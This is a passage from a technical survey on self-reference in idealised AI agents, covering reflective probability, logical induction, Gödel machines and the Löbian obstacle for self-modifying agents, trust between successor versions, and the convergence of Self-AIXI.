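The strict inequalities are essential. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, considers the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". As with the liar machine, a lower probability would make the sentence certainly true and a higher one would make it certainly false, so only 30 per cent is consistent. If the reasoner knew that its probability was exactly 30 per cent, it would know that the sentence was false. Under the reflection principle, it knows only that the figure is within any given margin of 30, however small, such as between 29.99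 and 30.01. It assigns a 30 per cent chance to the figure being very slightly below 30.

The approximation error is therefore smaller than any fraction one can name. The existence proof uses Kakutani's theorem, like the one for reflective oracles, and gives no way to compute the probabilities. Sam Eisenstat and a co-author later found a limit-computable version, presented in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*.

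There are two other sacrifices. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* considers a sentence *G* that is true exactly when the reasoner gives it a probability below 1. If that probability were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this, and so certain of *G*. The probability must therefore be 1. The reasoner is then certain that the probability of *G* is below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. No ordinary number fits, since any number below 1 is at least 1/*n* below it for some whole number *n*. The reasoner therefore has to believe in infinitely large "whole numbers", and it gives probability zero to all the theories that are true of the ordinary ones.

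The reasoner also gives up something similar to what Alexander's machine gives up. The reflection principle is true of the reasoner, but it is stated from outside. According to *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, the reasoner can't assign positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and an internal version of the principle.

### A market in sentences

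*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that a computer could run, given enough time. It treats probabilities as prices. A share in a logical sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a probability of 0.5 on day *n* means anyone can buy or sell a share that day for 50 cents. A slow theorem prover settles one sentence after another as trading continues. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. "Efficient" means that the strategy's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

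The introspection theorem covers any series of sentences $\phi_n$ and bounds $a_n$ and $b_n$ that a program can generate efficiently. For any efficiently generated margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$ that also shrink to zero, such that

$$a_n+\delta_n<P_n(\phi_n)<b_n-\delta_n\;\Rightarrow\;P_n\big(a_n<P_n(\phi_n)<b_n\big)>1-\varepsilon_n$$

If the price lies outside the bounds by more than the margin, the probability on the right is below $\varepsilon_n$. Suppose the bounds are 0.3 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.01. If the price of φ is 0.35, the reasoner must be nearly certain that the price is between the bounds. If the price is 0.305, the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because 0.305 is within 0.01 of the lower bound.

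The proof in the full-length paper *Logical Induction* (2016) works because the reasoner's prices are outputs of a computation, which the theorem prover will eventually confirm. If the reasoner kept underpricing true statements about its own prices, a trader could buy them and collect $1 per share once they were proved. The proof needs the margin because traders' orders must vary continuously with price. A trader can't switch from buying nothing to buying a full share at exactly 0.3, so it phases in its purchases across the margin.

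Continuity also handles the liar paradox. For a series of sentences that each mean "my price today is below *p*", the price converges to *p*, because traders buy when it is clearly lower and sell when it is clearly higher. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you are to assign this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at 10am tomorrow. Your probability should settle so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will find it above or below.

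Self-trust requires a similar concession. Roughly, if a reasoner trusts its future self and learns that it will later give φ a probability above *p*, it should now give φ a probability of at least *p*. This fails for the sentence "I will later give this sentence a probability below *p*". If the reasoner learns that the later probability is above *p*, it knows the sentence is false. Exact access to its later beliefs therefore lets it improve on them. To avoid this, Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem replaces the sharp cutoff at *p* with a weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a short interval. With that change, the reasoner trusts its later conclusions in the limit.

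If a logical inductor's axioms are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that the theorem prover won't find a contradiction in them within any given computable number of steps. But it never becomes certain that no contradiction exists, because the axioms can't prove their own consistency and the inductor's probability for an unprovable sentence stays below 1 even in the limit.

All these guarantees are asymptotic, with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. The reasoner could be badly wrong about itself for the first million days without violating any of the theorems. Christiano's reasoner has no such delay, but nobody can run it.

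### From arithmetic to reward

An ideal knower of arithmetic has no environment, actions or rewards. Koellner points out that it knows every truth of first-order logic, most of which contain more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Weakening the knower doesn't remove Reinhardt's contradiction. The derivation takes only seven lines, and an agent that accepts its premises and can follow it will reach the contradiction.

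Being incomputable doesn't exempt a machine either. The derivation doesn't depend on a program printing the list, so any set that arithmetic can define could replace $W_e$. AIXI isn't computable, but arithmetic can define what it does because of its place in the arithmetical hierarchy. AIXI is exempt instead because none of its hypotheses contains a sentence such as *K*(φ), so it has no beliefs about its own reasoning.

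Researchers disagree about how much the proof-based results matter for practical agents. According to a summary of MIRI's position in an exchange published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, obstacles to proof would also be obstacles for practical reasoners. A MIRI researcher replied that the systems MIRI had in mind needn't resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The case for applying the results to practical agents is strongest when an agent treats some conclusions as certain, because those conclusions form a list like the ones Reinhardt studied. An agent that is 99.9 per cent confident in its own reasoning doesn't meet the assumptions of his theorem.

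Logical induction comes closer to what a universal agent needs. In the limit, its probabilities for sequences of bits dominate those of Solomonoff's prior, so it predicts about as well, and it also assigns probabilities to statements about itself. But it doesn't choose actions, and accurate beliefs about oneself don't guarantee good choices. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example using Christiano's reflection principle. Let *G* be true exactly when its own probability is below 0.1, which forces that probability to be 0.1. Option A pays 10 if *G* is false and nothing if it is true, while option B always pays 5. A is worth 9 on average. But suppose the agent is sure it will choose B. The reflection principle doesn't constrain its beliefs about what would be true if it chose A, so it may consistently think that *G* would then probably be true. It therefore values A at less than 5 and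 chooses B, as it expected.

An agent can often earn reward without a proof that its reasoning is sound. For example, if it proves that the left button gives more reward, it can press left. It needs to know that *K*(φ) implies φ when it has to rely on conclusions it hasn't reached yet, such as when deciding whether to hand control to a rewritten version of itself. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* calls the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The paper offers ways around this obstacle for agents that rely on proof, but only "a very crude extension" to agents that maximise expected utility.

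## How does access to its own code help an agent improve itself?

An agent can get better without changing its code. AIXI learns by updating its weights, but the formula that chooses its actions stays the same. Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if, in the long run, it earns on average as much as an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Despite the name, a self-optimising agent doesn't alter its own code. Self-improvement in the stricter sense means an agent rewrites its code to do better. To do this sensibly, it has to know what the code is and what a change would do.

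AIXI would gain nothing from rewriting its own code. As Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, AIXI's formula takes the best action at every later step, so it already assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. Rewriting matters for machines with limited speed and memory, because their reward depends partly on how good their code is.

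Hutter designed a computable variant of AIXI, called AIXI(*t*,*l*). Before it starts to act, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length for programs of at most *l* bits that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. In every cycle it runs each of them for up to *t* steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. With *l* = 100, there could be about 10³⁰ programs to run per cycle. The proof-searching code is a fixed part of the machine, so the machine could never adopt a faster method, even if one existed.

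### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) removed this restriction. His machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One is an ordinary problem solver that interacts with the environment and may perform quite poorly. The other searches for proofs that a change to the machine's software would be useful. The machine can rewrite both programs.

The proofs start from axioms that the programmer stores in the machine. They cover:

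- **The hardware:** how each instruction changes the memory. For example, the counter that marks the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- **The initial state:** what the memory contains at the start, including the software. Schmidhuber sees no circularity in this, since a program can print itself, as a quine does.
- **The environment:** whatever the programmer knows about it, such as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
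- **Rewards and costs:** for example, that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
- **The utility function:** what the machine is trying to maximise.

A typical utility function is the expected reward from now until the end of the machine's life at time *T*. Writing *s* for the machine's memory state, *Env* for the state of the environment and *r* for the reward at each step, it is

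$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big]$$

where μ is the distribution that governs the environment. Because time spent searching for proofs is time not spent earning, this function automatically counts the cost of the search.

The searcher runs short programs that write proofs, rather than going through all proofs in order of length. It gives each program a share of the time according to its prior probability, so simpler ones get more. If one of these programs would find a proof in *n* steps, the searcher finds one in at most a constant multiple of *n*. The constant can be very large. For a program of ten instructions, each chosen from 64, it is about 64¹⁰, or 10¹⁸. But the searcher is part of the agent's software, so a rewrite could replace it with a faster one.

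The search ends when it produces a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem. The machine has a single bit, the switchbit, which starts at 0, and a stretch of memory that holds a candidate program for rewriting the software. The target theorem concerns a particular time $t_1$ in the near future:

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=1),Env(t_1)]>u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=0),Env(t_1)]$$

The symbol ⊕ means that the switchbit takes the value shown and the rest of the state stays the same. The left side is the utility of running the candidate program, and the right side is the utility of keeping the current software, which would continue searching. Once the machine has the proof, it checks that $t_1$ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ is over and transfers control to the candidate program. That program may rewrite almost everything, including the searcher.

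### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem rules out the possibility that the machine would take the first improvement it found and miss a better one. If the utility function can be written in the formal language and the axioms are consistent, then whenever the machine carries out a rewrite after proving a target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find an alternative.

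In the proof, keeping the present software means continuing the search, so the right side of the target theorem already includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find later. If waiting for one of them were better than switching now, the theorem would be false.

Suppose a machine lives for 1,000 cycles and earns 1 per cycle. At cycle 100 it finds a rewrite that would earn 2 per cycle but delete the searcher, for a total of 1,800 over the remaining 900 cycles. If it kept searching, it would find a rewrite at cycle 500 that earns 4 per cycle, for a total of 400 + 2,000 = 2,400, so the target theorem for the early rewrite is false. An early rewrite that earns 2 per cycle but leaves the searcher running at full speed would earn 800 + 2,000 = 2,800, so the machine should accept it if it can prove this.

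According to Schmidhuber, the proof for the first rewrite has to take into account all the later rewrites it makes possible, including any destructive ones. The machine also can't simply rewrite its utility function to get a higher score, because it would have to prove that the new function is better according to the old one.

The theorem requires that the target theorems the machine proves are true, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Suppose the axioms are consistent, but one states that the left button always gives a reward when in fact only the right one does. The machine could then prove that it should delete its searcher and press left forever, and it would receive no reward. "Globally optimal" also means optimal only in comparison with the rewrites that the machine's own searcher would have found.

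### Does the theorem justify consciousness?

In a companion paper, *Gödel Machines: Towards a Technical Justification of Consciousness*, Schmidhuber observes that nobody had shown consciousness to be useful for solving problems. He calls his machine "conscious" or "self-aware" in the sense that its entire behaviour is open to introspection and modification. He argues that the machine is optimal because of this total self-reference, and that the theorem therefore gives consciousness its first technical justification.

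The machine has complete access to its code but only partial access to its running state. It has an instruction that copies part of its memory into a proof as a theorem with a time stamp. Reading takes time, so in Schmidhuber's example the machine calls this instruction at cycle 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem about what four bits contained at cycle 7,775,555. Some parts of memory, such as the counter that marks the current instruction, change whenever the machine tries to read them. The reading procedure first checks for this and does nothing if the result would be unreliable. The machine can sometimes deduce the missing value from its code instead, but Schmidhuber accepts that other values may be impossible to deduce. He compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. The machine also can't rewrite its clock or its input.

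The theorem doesn't establish that even this much access is useful, because it doesn't compare a machine that has it with one that doesn't. The same proof applies word for word to a machine that has a fixed searcher and may rewrite only its problem solver. Any rewrite that machine carries out is better than waiting for another one, so global optimality holds for both full and partial access.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. If the searcher takes half the machine's time and never proves a target theorem, the machine gains nothing from its full access and may earn half as much as a twin that runs only the problem solver.

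The argument for access is instead that it makes particular rewrites possible. Schmidhuber imagines a Gödel machine that begins with AIXI(*t*,*l*) as its problem solver, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. AIXI(*t*,*l*) would earn nothing during its enormous set-up phase. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up and start pressing the lever. A machine that could not do this would have to finish the set-up first. The Gödel machine may also delete its proof searcher, which it no longer needs in this environment. That would be an improvement under the theorem, even though the machine would lose the introspection that Schmidhuber equates with consciousness.

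### Useful rewrites that the machine can't prove useful

A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it can't prove would help. It can't prove some of them only because it doesn't have enough time, and others because no proof exists.

For example, suppose a machine with an unlimited life spends a tenth of its time looking for a proof of "0 = 1" from its own axioms, because finding one would earn more than everything else put together. If the axioms are consistent, the search will never succeed, and the machine should delete it. But a proof that deleting it is better would also prove that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove this if its axioms are consistent, so it keeps searching forever.

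Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. People can't prove such a rewrite useful, but they often adopt a change because it has worked well in trials, which a Gödel machine that requires certainty can't do. However, a Gödel machine's proofs can include probabilities, so it can act on evidence if someone supplies axioms that connect that evidence to expected reward.

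By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program does. Schmidhuber argues that this is less of a problem than it might seem, because a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life, and limited rewrites are often easy to assess. He gives the example of an agent whose fridge is empty half an hour before the shops close. The agent can prove that it should set off now without working out the best route or calculating the exact utility of each option.

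### The Löbian obstacle

Self-rewrites are hardest to justify when the new version will still make decisions by proof. Fallenstein and Soares study this case in a simplified relative of the Gödel machine. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests alternatives. The agent accepts a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal theory *T*, that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Otherwise it takes the default action.

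The designers have a simple argument that this agent does at least as well as its default. It takes either the default action or one that *T* proves to be at least as good, and the designers believe that what *T* proves is true. They can therefore approve of the agent without predicting any of its actions.

Now suppose the agent considers a rewrite that keeps its design but improves its suggester. It would like to reuse the designers' argument. By reading the new code, it can prove that the new version will take either its default action or an action that comes with a proof. But to conclude that the proved actions are at least as good as the default, the agent needs the principle that whatever the new version proves is true.

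If the new version also reasons in *T*, Löb's theorem makes this principle useless, because the agent could then prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and so justify anything. Without the principle, the agent can't complete its argument for the new version, so it can't approve it. More access to the code wouldn't remove this problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, since the agent already knows every line of both versions.

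The obstacle weakens one of Schmidhuber's examples. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small effort of making the change. But within the machine's lifetime, a faster searcher will find proofs that the old one would not have reached, and the machine will carry out the rewrites they support. It therefore has to rule out that these extra rewrites do harm. The obvious argument is that a rewrite is good if there is a proof that it is good, but the machine can't assume that. There may be another proof that the faster searcher is better, so a Gödel machine could still improve its searcher. The difficulty doesn't arise when the machine speeds up only its problem solver.

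Fallenstein and Soares also show why an agent shouldn't simply trust itself. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to get pressed, no matter when or by whom. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves its code unchanged. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Because it trusts its future proofs, it concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its future proofs can't justify waiting this way, so it presses the button immediately.

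### Ways around the obstacle

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each version a weaker theory than the one before. Let $T_0$ be a standard set theory, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_7$ can approve a successor that reasons in $T_6$, which can approve one that reasons in $T_5$, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reaches $T_0$ and can't approve another in this way.

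Fallenstein and Soares report a more promising sequence in which each theory trusts the next, so there is no limit to the number of rewrites. The trust covers only statements that a property holds at every time, and a program must be able to check that property for any given time. "Up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" is such a property if the environment is computable. They show that a comparison of total discounted rewards can also be written as a statement of this kind if a program can compute the rewards and discounts.

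Other researchers have changed the logic itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) notes that one could restrict a machine to rewriting only some parts of its source code, and develops an alternative based on a nonstandard notion of when a statement is assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science become inconsistent for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. It offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

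Another response is to let the agent reason with probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But this doesn't guarantee a solution. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the procrastination paradox also affects Christiano's probabilistic reasoner, in almost the same form.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper's terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that later self when given the chance. The paper studies agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

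One version of this agent chooses its whole policy at once. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If reward depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already chosen all its future actions, so it doesn't need to trust a later self to make decisions. Demski and colleagues want a result that applies when the agent can't predict what its later self will do.

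Another version chooses one action at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to choose between a green and a red button twice. It knows which attempt it is on but does not remember its first choice. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it chooses red on the other attempt, red has an expected value of $4 and green $2, so it chooses red. Such an agent would want to modify itself so that it always chooses green. Demski and colleagues prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself if this kind of trap never arises, but they find the result unsatisfying because it rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

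These theorems give conditions under which an agent has no reason to change itself, whereas the Gödel machine was meant to recognise changes for the better. The theorems assume an agent that already finds the action with the highest expected utility. Such an agent can't improve its reasoning by rewriting it, so the theorems leave out the case where access to its own code would be most valuable.

### Learning a model of oneself

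*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes self-modelling agents, which learn a model of themselves as well as of their environment and use it to estimate what a change would do. For example, such an agent can estimate whether more computing resources would be worth having, based on what it has learned about how its own performance varies. An agent that plans with AIXI's formula can't do this, because the formula assumes perfect planning whatever the hardware. Hibbard also uses self-models to help an agent avoid being predicted by others and to keep its behaviour consistent with its utility function.

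An agent with a learned self-model doesn't need a proof before it can act, but the model can be wrong, whereas the Gödel machine's axioms describe its code exactly. Hibbard thinks ethical properties of AI systems are difficult to prove, and proposes estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it. He also argues that a finite universe needs only finite definitions of AI, which avoid the mathematical problems of infinite sets. Finiteness removes undecidability, but checking still takes computation, and an agent can't check every future decision of a successor that thinks faster than it does.

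### Self-modification by imperfect agents

If an agent acts on estimates, its errors may affect the next version of itself. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied slightly imperfect agents in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

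In Everitt's model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the name of the policy it will follow next. Not every policy can have a name. With two names and two ordinary actions, there are four possible actions. If a policy had to respond to only two histories, there would be 4² = 16 possible policies, and at most two of them would have names. Adding more names also adds more actions, and so more policies. Even an infinite list of names leaves out some policies, such as one that acts differently from the *n*th named policy after the *n*th history. This diagonal argument shows that self-modification can't reach every policy, since an agent can't turn itself into a policy it has no way to specify. The limit matters little for a computable agent, because a program's text can serve as its name.

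Tětek and colleagues compare several kinds of imperfection. The agent receives between 0 and 1 of utility at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so the most it can expect is 1/(1 − γ). If the agent's only fault is that it may choose an action up to ε worse than the best, then the value it can lose by step *t* is, in the worst case and up to a constant factor,

$$\min\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

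With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can expect a total discounted utility of at most 10, and its possible loss grows from 0.01 at the first step to the full 10 by step 67. Because the agent discounts future utility, a rewrite that gives up all utility from 66 steps ahead onwards lowers the total, as the agent values it now, by only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is within its margin of error, so it may accept the rewrite. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would choose again at every step, with an error of at most 0.01 each time. With γ = 0.99, the possible loss takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

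Agents that choose perfectly but have inaccurate knowledge do much better. If the agent's utility function is off by up to ε, the loss is at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 in the same example, however long the agent runs. Inaccurate beliefs about the environment can cause a loss of about 1.65 out of 10, which also doesn't grow with time. In both cases the agent loses no more than it would without the ability to self-modify, because it never accepts a change it judges to be worse. An error in its discount factor has a similarly stable effect.

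These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't expect every such agent to perform so badly. They assume the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. Their agent is also dualistic, and its beliefs concern percepts, so the result about inaccurate knowledge doesn't cover an agent with a false model of its own code. If that false model led the agent to misjudge a rewrite's effects, the error would resemble a suboptimal choice, the kind of error that can compound.

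### Tests in place of proofs

Working systems named after the Gödel machine do not use its proofs. *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a large language model to rewrite its own program, including the part that does the rewriting, without a fixed routine for making improvements. It decides what to do next based on how well the new code performs. In tests on mathematical reasoning and other tasks, it did better than agents designed by hand.

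The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent from 2025, keeps an archive of its versions, lets them modify their own code and tests the results on programming problems. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. A version's score imperfectly predicts how good its descendants will be, so later work judges each version by the combined results of all its descendants. Under idealised assumptions, knowing exactly how productive each line of descent would be is enough to imitate a Gödel machine.

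Under those assumptions, the agent can repeat trials, and only the final version's score counts. The original Gödel machine had only one life. Schmidhuber points out that testing a lifelong policy by simply running it would take that whole life, leaving no time to use the result. Proof was meant to replace such tests. The newer agents also have much less access to themselves than he had in mind. They read and rewrite the program around a language model but don't change the model's parameters, which account for most of their ability.

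Proof may still have a narrower use. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a self-modifying system should accept a change only if a small, trusted program has checked a proof about it. An untrusted language model can then suggest both the change and the proof. Her main example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can be changed. The system accepts a new rule under which applying the number 2 to 3 and 4 multiplies all three to give 24, because a proof shows that every program that already worked still gives the same result. It rejects a rule that would double every numerical result, since no such proof exists.

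The system can even change the standard that a proof has to meet, but only if a checker one level up approves, much as each theory in the descending sequence justifies trust in the one below it. Amin's proofs are practical because they establish much less than a target theorem does. They show that a change preserves what already works, but not that it is an improvement.

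## Can predicting oneself take the place of planning?

An agent that never rewrites its code can still use a self-model to save computation. Before each action, AIXI works out the best response to everything that could happen for the rest of its life. With two possible actions and two possible percepts at each step, planning 20 steps ahead covers 4²⁰, or about a trillion, histories. AIXI repeats this calculation after each percept. If it could predict its later actions, it would not have to work them out by planning.

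The game-playing systems AlphaZero and MuZero partly replace planning with self-prediction. They search ahead, train a network to predict the moves that the search picks, and use the network to guide later searches. This works well in practice, but there was little theory to explain when it leads to optimal play. In 2023, *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, took the idea to its limit with Self-AIXI, a universal agent that optimises only its next action and predicts its own later ones.

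### Two mixtures and one maximum

Self-AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture of environments, $\xi$, as AIXI does. It also has a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which treats the agent's own past actions as data about which policy it is following:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid h,a)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two policies, one that presses left nine times in ten and one that presses left one time in ten. After it presses left once, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent expects to press left again with probability 0.82.

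The agent then chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action *a* now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every future step, but this one has a single maximum.

In the noiseless two-button box with two cycles left, the left button is good with probability 2/3. AIXI knows it will press the good button once it has seen the first result, so it expects 2/3 + 1 = 5/3 from starting with left. A new Self-AIXI that expects to make its second press at random values starting with left at only 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6. It still prefers left, since it values starting with right at 5/6. As it plays more boxes, its self-model increasingly predicts that its second press will be the good button, and its estimate for left rises towards 5/3.

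The best single action is always worth at least as much as the behaviour the agent predicted for itself. Each small improvement becomes part of the history, the self-model learns to predict it, and the next improvement builds on it.

### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI. Write $V^{*}_{\xi}(h)$ for the reward that AIXI would expect from history *h* onwards and $V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)$ for the corresponding figure for Self-AIXI. For every environment $\mu$ in the hypothesis class,

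$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

The average is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in $\mu$. Both values are calculated using the mixture $\xi$. Another theorem covers the reward each agent would actually get in $\mu$, provided that $\xi$ also learns to predict what would follow AIXI's actions. In both theorems, AIXI starts from the history Self-AIXI has already produced, so an early mistake that can't be undone doesn't count against Self-AIXI.

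The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy has positive weight in its policy class. The self-model then learns to predict the agent's actions, so the gain from replacing a predicted action with a better one shrinks to zero. A policy is optimal if changing a single action would not improve it after any possible history. But the self-model becomes accurate only along the history that actually occurs.

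The other assumption fills this gap. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the shortfall, the difference between the best possible value and the value of the agent's predicted behaviour. The proof needs

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\Delta(h,a,e)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h,a,e)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

The action *a* is the one the agent takes on the right-hand side and the one that would leave the largest shortfall on the left. With γ = 0.9, the left side may be larger than the right-hand expectation, but only by less than about 11 per cent. If it stays within that limit and the remaining one-step improvement is below β, the total shortfall is below β/(1 − γ(1 + α)). For the same γ, with β = 0.001 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 0.018.

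Catt and colleagues call such a policy "sensible off-policy", and later papers call it "reasonable off-policy". Catt and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that Self-AIXI meets the condition outside a few exotic cases. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, cite the convergence as following from expressive enough classes and leave the condition out. They also add a term that pulls the self-model towards the optimal policy, which the agent could know only by planning.

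### The self-optimising property

A policy π is self-optimising in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability one when π acts in $\mu$. The standard of comparison is an agent that knows $\mu$ and starts from the same history. An agent stuck in a trap therefore passes, since nobody could do better from there.

Hutter proved that AIXI has this property whenever the class allows it, but the condition is strong. Some sequence of policies must have a shortfall that vanishes, along the same history, in every environment of the class, including the false ones. In the noisy two-button box with γ = 0.9, an agent that has learned that left is good will keep pressing left. If right were good after all, relearning would take longer than the ten or so steps that matter to the agent, so its shortfall in that false environment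 stays large. An agent that looks further ahead as it ages could relearn in time. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no well-known class that meets the condition when the discount factor is fixed.

Their version of the theorem for Self-AIXI also requires that, after every history, the behaviour the self-model predicts be worth nearly as much as those good policies, with a margin that shrinks to zero. They leave open whether any interesting pair of classes satisfies all of these conditions. The theorem therefore gives little reassurance about an agent whose self-model starts out poor.

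### Getting the agent into its own policy class

Wyeth criticises both assumptions behind the convergence theorem. Catt and colleagues require Self-AIXI's policy to be in its own policy class but give no class that contains it. Adding the policy to the class doesn't work, because the addition changes $\zeta$ and therefore the values of actions. The agent may then choose differently, and its new policy may again be missing from the class.

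Wyeth and colleagues solved this in 2025 with reflective oracles, which can answer questions about machines that consult them. Their class contains every policy that a machine with the oracle can carry out. It includes both the mixture $\zeta$ over the class and Self-AIXI, which can let the oracle break ties, as the reflective version of AIXI does. One version of the theorem requires environments whose probabilities a program can calculate to any precision, but no program can list all such environments. In another version, policies and environments share an oracle, and each mixture can then cover its whole class.

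The same paper corrects the formula for $Q$. One equation in Catt and colleagues' 2023 paper weights the agent's possible policies without accounting for the action it is considering. Wyeth and colleagues think the agent should update the weights on that action too, which fits the rest of the 2023 paper better.

Whether the agent makes this update can decide what it does. Suppose it is deciding whether to jump into the sea. It gives weight 0.4 to a bold policy that jumps nine times in ten and then swims, and 0.6 to a timid one that jumps one time in ten and then sinks. Without the update, it expects to swim with probability 0.4 if it jumps. If it updates, it treats jumping as evidence that it is bold, and its probability of swimming rises to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86.

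### Sink or swim

Wyeth calls the remaining off-policy condition inscrutable and says it "essentially assumes the conclusion". An example credited to a researcher known as Diffractor illustrates the problem. An agent wants to get from one island to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown.

Suppose staying is worth 0.5, swimming across is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI plans to jump and then swim, so it values jumping at 1. Self-AIXI has to predict what it will do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability *p*, jumping is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*, so it jumps only if *p* is above 0.5.

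At *p* = 0.4 the agent stays, but its forecast is wrong, because in the water it would compare 1 with 0 and swim, whatever the value of *p*. It never learns this, because "stay, but swim if you are ever in the water" and "stay, but sink if you are ever in the water" predict the same behaviour on land, and their relative weights don't change however long it stays. The agent can therefore have a self-model that correctly predicts everything it actually does and still stay on the wrong island forever.

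If the crossing takes many choices, a small doubt about making each one can keep the agent from jumping in. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes and the agent drowns if it stops before the last one. If it thinks it will make each stroke with probability 0.95, it calculates a 0.60 probability of arriving and jumps in. If it thinks the probability is 0.9 per stroke, its chance of arriving falls to 0.35 and it stays where it is.

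The example also supports the charge that the condition assumes what it should prove. Suppose the agent lives forever with γ = 0.9. It gets 0.5 per step on the first island, nothing in the step when it jumps, and 1 per step once it starts swimming. Jumping is worth 0.9*p*, so an agent that expects to keep staying will stay if *p* is at most 0.556. The best policy is worth 0.9, so the shortfall after staying is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. For an agent that stays, the shortfall after jumping is 1 − *p*, which is at least 0.444. The condition requires it to be less than 0.4/0.9, which is also 0.444, so only agents that would jump anyway can meet it.

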